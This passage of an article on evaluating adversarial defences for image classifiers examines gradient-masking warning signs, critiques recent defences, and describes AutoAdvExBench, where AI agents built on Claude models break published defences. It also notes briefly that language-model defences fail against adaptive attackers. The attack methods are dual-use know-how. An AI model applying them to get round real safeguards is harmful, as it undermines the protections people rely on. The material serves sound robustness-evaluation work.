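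| The same, with gradients averaged over random choices | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| The same, with further tuning and a logit-margin loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

AutoAttack's 61.8% is lower than the claimed 72% because the defenders had used larger models, trained for longer, which they did not release. The largest single drop on CIFAR-10 came from removing CrossMax during the attack. CrossMax passes on only one layer's score for each class, and a small change in the image can switch which layer that is, which probably explains why its gradient is of so little use to an attack.

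All these techniques were available by 2018. Zhang and colleagues conclude that breaking a defence now mostly means applying known methods carefully, and that defenders should try all of those methods before claiming robustness. They still mention uses for the defence's ideas in visualising what a model has learned and in generating images.

The attackers' first version also had a bug. It ran several attacks in sequence and measured each stage's budget from the previous stage's result, so the changes could grow far beyond 8/255. Fort, one of the defence's inventors, found the bug. In the corrected version, one program saves the adversarial images and a separate one checks the size of the changes and runs the original defence on the images. The corrected attack still broke the defence, as a corrected attack had after the faulty 2018 copy of stochastic activation pruning.

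### Masked networks without the warning signs

Researchers have tested the checklist less than the defences. In 2022, Gomes measured several of its signs on CIFAR-10 networks and judged that six of the networks were masking their gradients. The table gives the accuracy of these six under different attacks, all with a budget of 8/255 except the one in the fourth column. The last row shows a network that Gomes judged sound.

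| Network | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | PGD, no budget | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on steps to the least likely class, 16/255 | 57.0% | 3.0% | 8.0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| Trained on FGSM, 8/255, collapsed | 73.0% | 0% | 2.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on FGSM, 16/255 | 77.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gradient clipping | 54.0% | 11.5% | 41.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 4.0% | 39.0% |
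| Feature scatter | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 0% | 39.0% |
| Trained on PGD, 16/255 | 39.0% | 38.0% | 36.0% | 0% | 33.0% |

The one-step attack did not beat the iterative one on any of the six masked networks, and the unlimited attack fell short on only one. SPSA beat PGD on two of them, by half a point each time. All the accuracies are multiples of half a point, which suggests a test on about 200 images, so each difference may be a single image. On the sound network, SPSA beat PGD by two points. The black-box comparison alone would therefore have given more reason to suspect the sound network than any of the masked ones.

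The one-step test gives the wrong indication for networks trained on FGSM examples, because their gradients are misleading for a single step and FGSM is therefore much weaker than PGD against them. Gomes therefore added a check for a large gap between FGSM and stronger attacks. This check catches the collapsed networks, but it is not fully reliable either. In the same experiments, an ordinary undefended ResNet-18 kept 43% accuracy under FGSM and 0% under AutoAttack, a larger gap than for adversarial interpolation or feature scatter.

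The black-box sign depends on the strength of the black-box attack. Gomes ran SPSA with 256 samples and 15 steps, which left one undefended network with 12% accuracy, while PGD reduced it to zero. An attack this noisy can lose to PGD even when masked gradients badly weaken PGD, as it did on the network with gradient clipping. A clear sign of masking is therefore a good reason to distrust an evaluation, but an evaluator who sees no signs has learned little, especially if the comparison attacks were weak.

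Talluri's newer screening tool has a similar limit. Talluri reports that 92% of the configurations the tool flagged did mask gradients, but this figure does not measure how many masked models the tool missed.

### How recent papers use the checklist

Some defenders now cite their results on the checklist's tests as evidence that their gradients are not masked. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, add a module that rescales a network's activations. They report, as evidence that the module does not rely on obfuscated gradients, that attacks get stronger with more steps and larger budgets and that the white-box parts of AutoAttack beat the black-box Square Attack.

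Their own results show why these checks are not enough. The table gives the accuracy of an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with and without the module:

| Attack | Without the module | With the module | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 100 steps | 47.51% | 57.01% | 9.50 points |
| Carlini and Wagner's loss, 30 steps | 48.19% | 52.33% | 4.14 points |
| AutoAttack | 44.28% | 47.28% | 3.00 points |

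About two-thirds of the improvement under PGD disappears under AutoAttack, according to the paper's own figures. Without the module, 100 steps of PGD with the cross-entropy loss did slightly more damage than 30 steps with Carlini and Wagner's loss, but with the module they did much less. The module seems to weaken the cross-entropy attack as well as make the network somewhat more robust. One part of the training loss, which ranks the normal output above a deliberately worsened one, adds 8 points under PGD but only 1.9 under AutoAttack. The remaining three-point gain from the module may be real, though an attack designed for the module could reduce it.

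In *DRIFT*, Guesmi and Shafique (2025) place small trainable filters in front of an ImageNet classifier and choose among them at random. They train the filters so that the gradients through different filters point in different directions, hoping that an attacker who averages them will get only noise. A defended ResNet kept 53.78% accuracy under PGD with averaged gradients and a budget of 4/255.

The average of the filters' gradients still gives an attacker a useful direction, however. The main experiments use four filters, so an attacker can compute all four gradients exactly. If they are perpendicular and equally long, their sum has a cosine of 0.5 with each of them, so a step along the sum raises every filter's loss half as fast as a step made for that filter alone. To a first approximation, the attacker needs twice the L2 distance, which makes the attack moderately harder.

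Guesmi and Shafique try to rule out masking by comparing the computed gradient with finite differences along random directions of length 1. The median mismatch was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they consider small. But the median length of the gradient was 1.67, and a typical ImageNet input has 150,528 dimensions, so the slope along a random direction is only about 1/388 of that length, or 0.004. The mismatch is thus at least as large as the slope being tested.

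They also plot the loss around an image and find a smooth surface. The plot extends 3/255 along two directions that they describe as orthonormal, meaning that each has an L2 length of 1. An attack that changes every colour value by 4/255 moves the image an L2 distance of about 6.1, roughly 500 times as far. Almost any function looks smooth at the scale of the plot, including the loss of a network whose gradient is a poor guide over the distance of the attack. The tests against adaptive attacks are better evidence for the defence than either of these checks, but one result calls for caution. On the ResNet, an attack that ignored the filters left 53.44% accuracy, slightly less than PGD through the filters did. This did not happen on the other three networks.

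A warning sign can also appear for a reason unrelated to gradients. Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, attacked an object detector built from spiking neurons, which communicate in binary pulses. Ten steps of PGD reduced a standard measure of detection accuracy by 92.0%, while 100 steps of the stronger APGD reduced it by only 89.4%. Kang and Baek acknowledge that this result resembles obfuscated gradients but argue that the gradients are informative, partly because more steps removed more detections.

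That argument is sound, within limits. The attack minimises the detector's total confidence rather than its accuracy, and by that standard APGD was much better, removing 89.0% of detections compared with the weaker attack's 29.0%. It left fewer boxes, whereas many of those left by the weaker attack were wrong. The warning signs apply only when the attack optimises what the evaluator measures, and here it did not. Kang and Baek also cite the failure of transfer attacks, but this is weaker support because such attacks can fail even when both models are vulnerable.

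### Small changes and real attackers

All these evaluations test whether a model is robust to small changes to a given image. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, objected that few real attackers are restricted to such changes. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign or knock it over. Someone who wants to get a forbidden picture past a filter can crop it, draw on it or choose a different picture. These attackers don't need the change to be invisible, and they often don't start from a fixed image.

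The objection also concerns the accuracy that defenders give up on natural photographs. PGD training raised the share of these that Mądry and colleagues' wide CIFAR-10 network misclassified from 4.8% to 12.7%. This makes the "robust" network an easier target for an attacker who may choose any natural photograph, because that attacker only has to find one that the network already misclassifies.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues replied in 2019 that a model which fails against tiny changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones. This justifies small-norm attacks as a test that a secure model ought to pass, but it does not justify treating a higher score as greater security, because a defence can improve under one norm and remain weak everywhere else. Talluri cites a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths. When the attacker could pick the most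 damaging attack for each model, accuracy was below random guessing.

A few real settings fit the small-change model. In Mahmood and colleagues' ballot study, a dishonest printer must start from a given ballot and add a pattern that voters will not notice. Even there, the natural limit is what a voter would see after printing and scanning, which an L∞ budget describes only roughly.

Similarly, many defences of language models stop a fixed set of known attacks but fail against attackers who adapt to the defence. Attackers can usually give these models any text they like.

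### Can AI agents break defences?

If breaking a defence now mostly requires applying known methods carefully, an AI agent might be able to do it. AutoAdvExBench tests this by giving an agent a defence's paper and code and having it produce adversarial images that defeat the defence. The benchmark checks the images automatically by running the defence on them.

To build it, Carlini and his co-authors filtered 612,495 papers down to 211 varied defences with public code. They spent a few hours on each but could get only 46 to run. The others usually failed because the software was out of date or the instructions were incomplete. This low yield matters because outsiders cannot easily test a defence whose code no longer runs. The 46 papers gave 51 implementations. The researchers added 24 defences from a self-study course, which use similar ideas but have short, clean code.

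In March 2025 an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations broke 21% of them but only 54% of the exercises. Carlini and colleagues considered whether the models might simply remember published attacks, but found that adding the attack paper to the model's instructions did not significantly help, so not knowing the method was not the main obstacle at that time. They caution that breaking an implementation in the benchmark does not always refute the original defence, since some implementations are simplified or poorly tuned.

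By July 2025 the scores had risen. The conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences, while Claude Opus 4 alone broke 79% and 30%. Claude Opus 4 was barely better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the exercises but more than twice as good on real code, so results on clean exercises poorly predict results on research software. The scores are best read as a lower limit on what current agents could do, because they predate the much stronger programming agents of 2026. Some of the successes may not have required any analysis of the defence, because gradient-free search alone is enough to break many defences.
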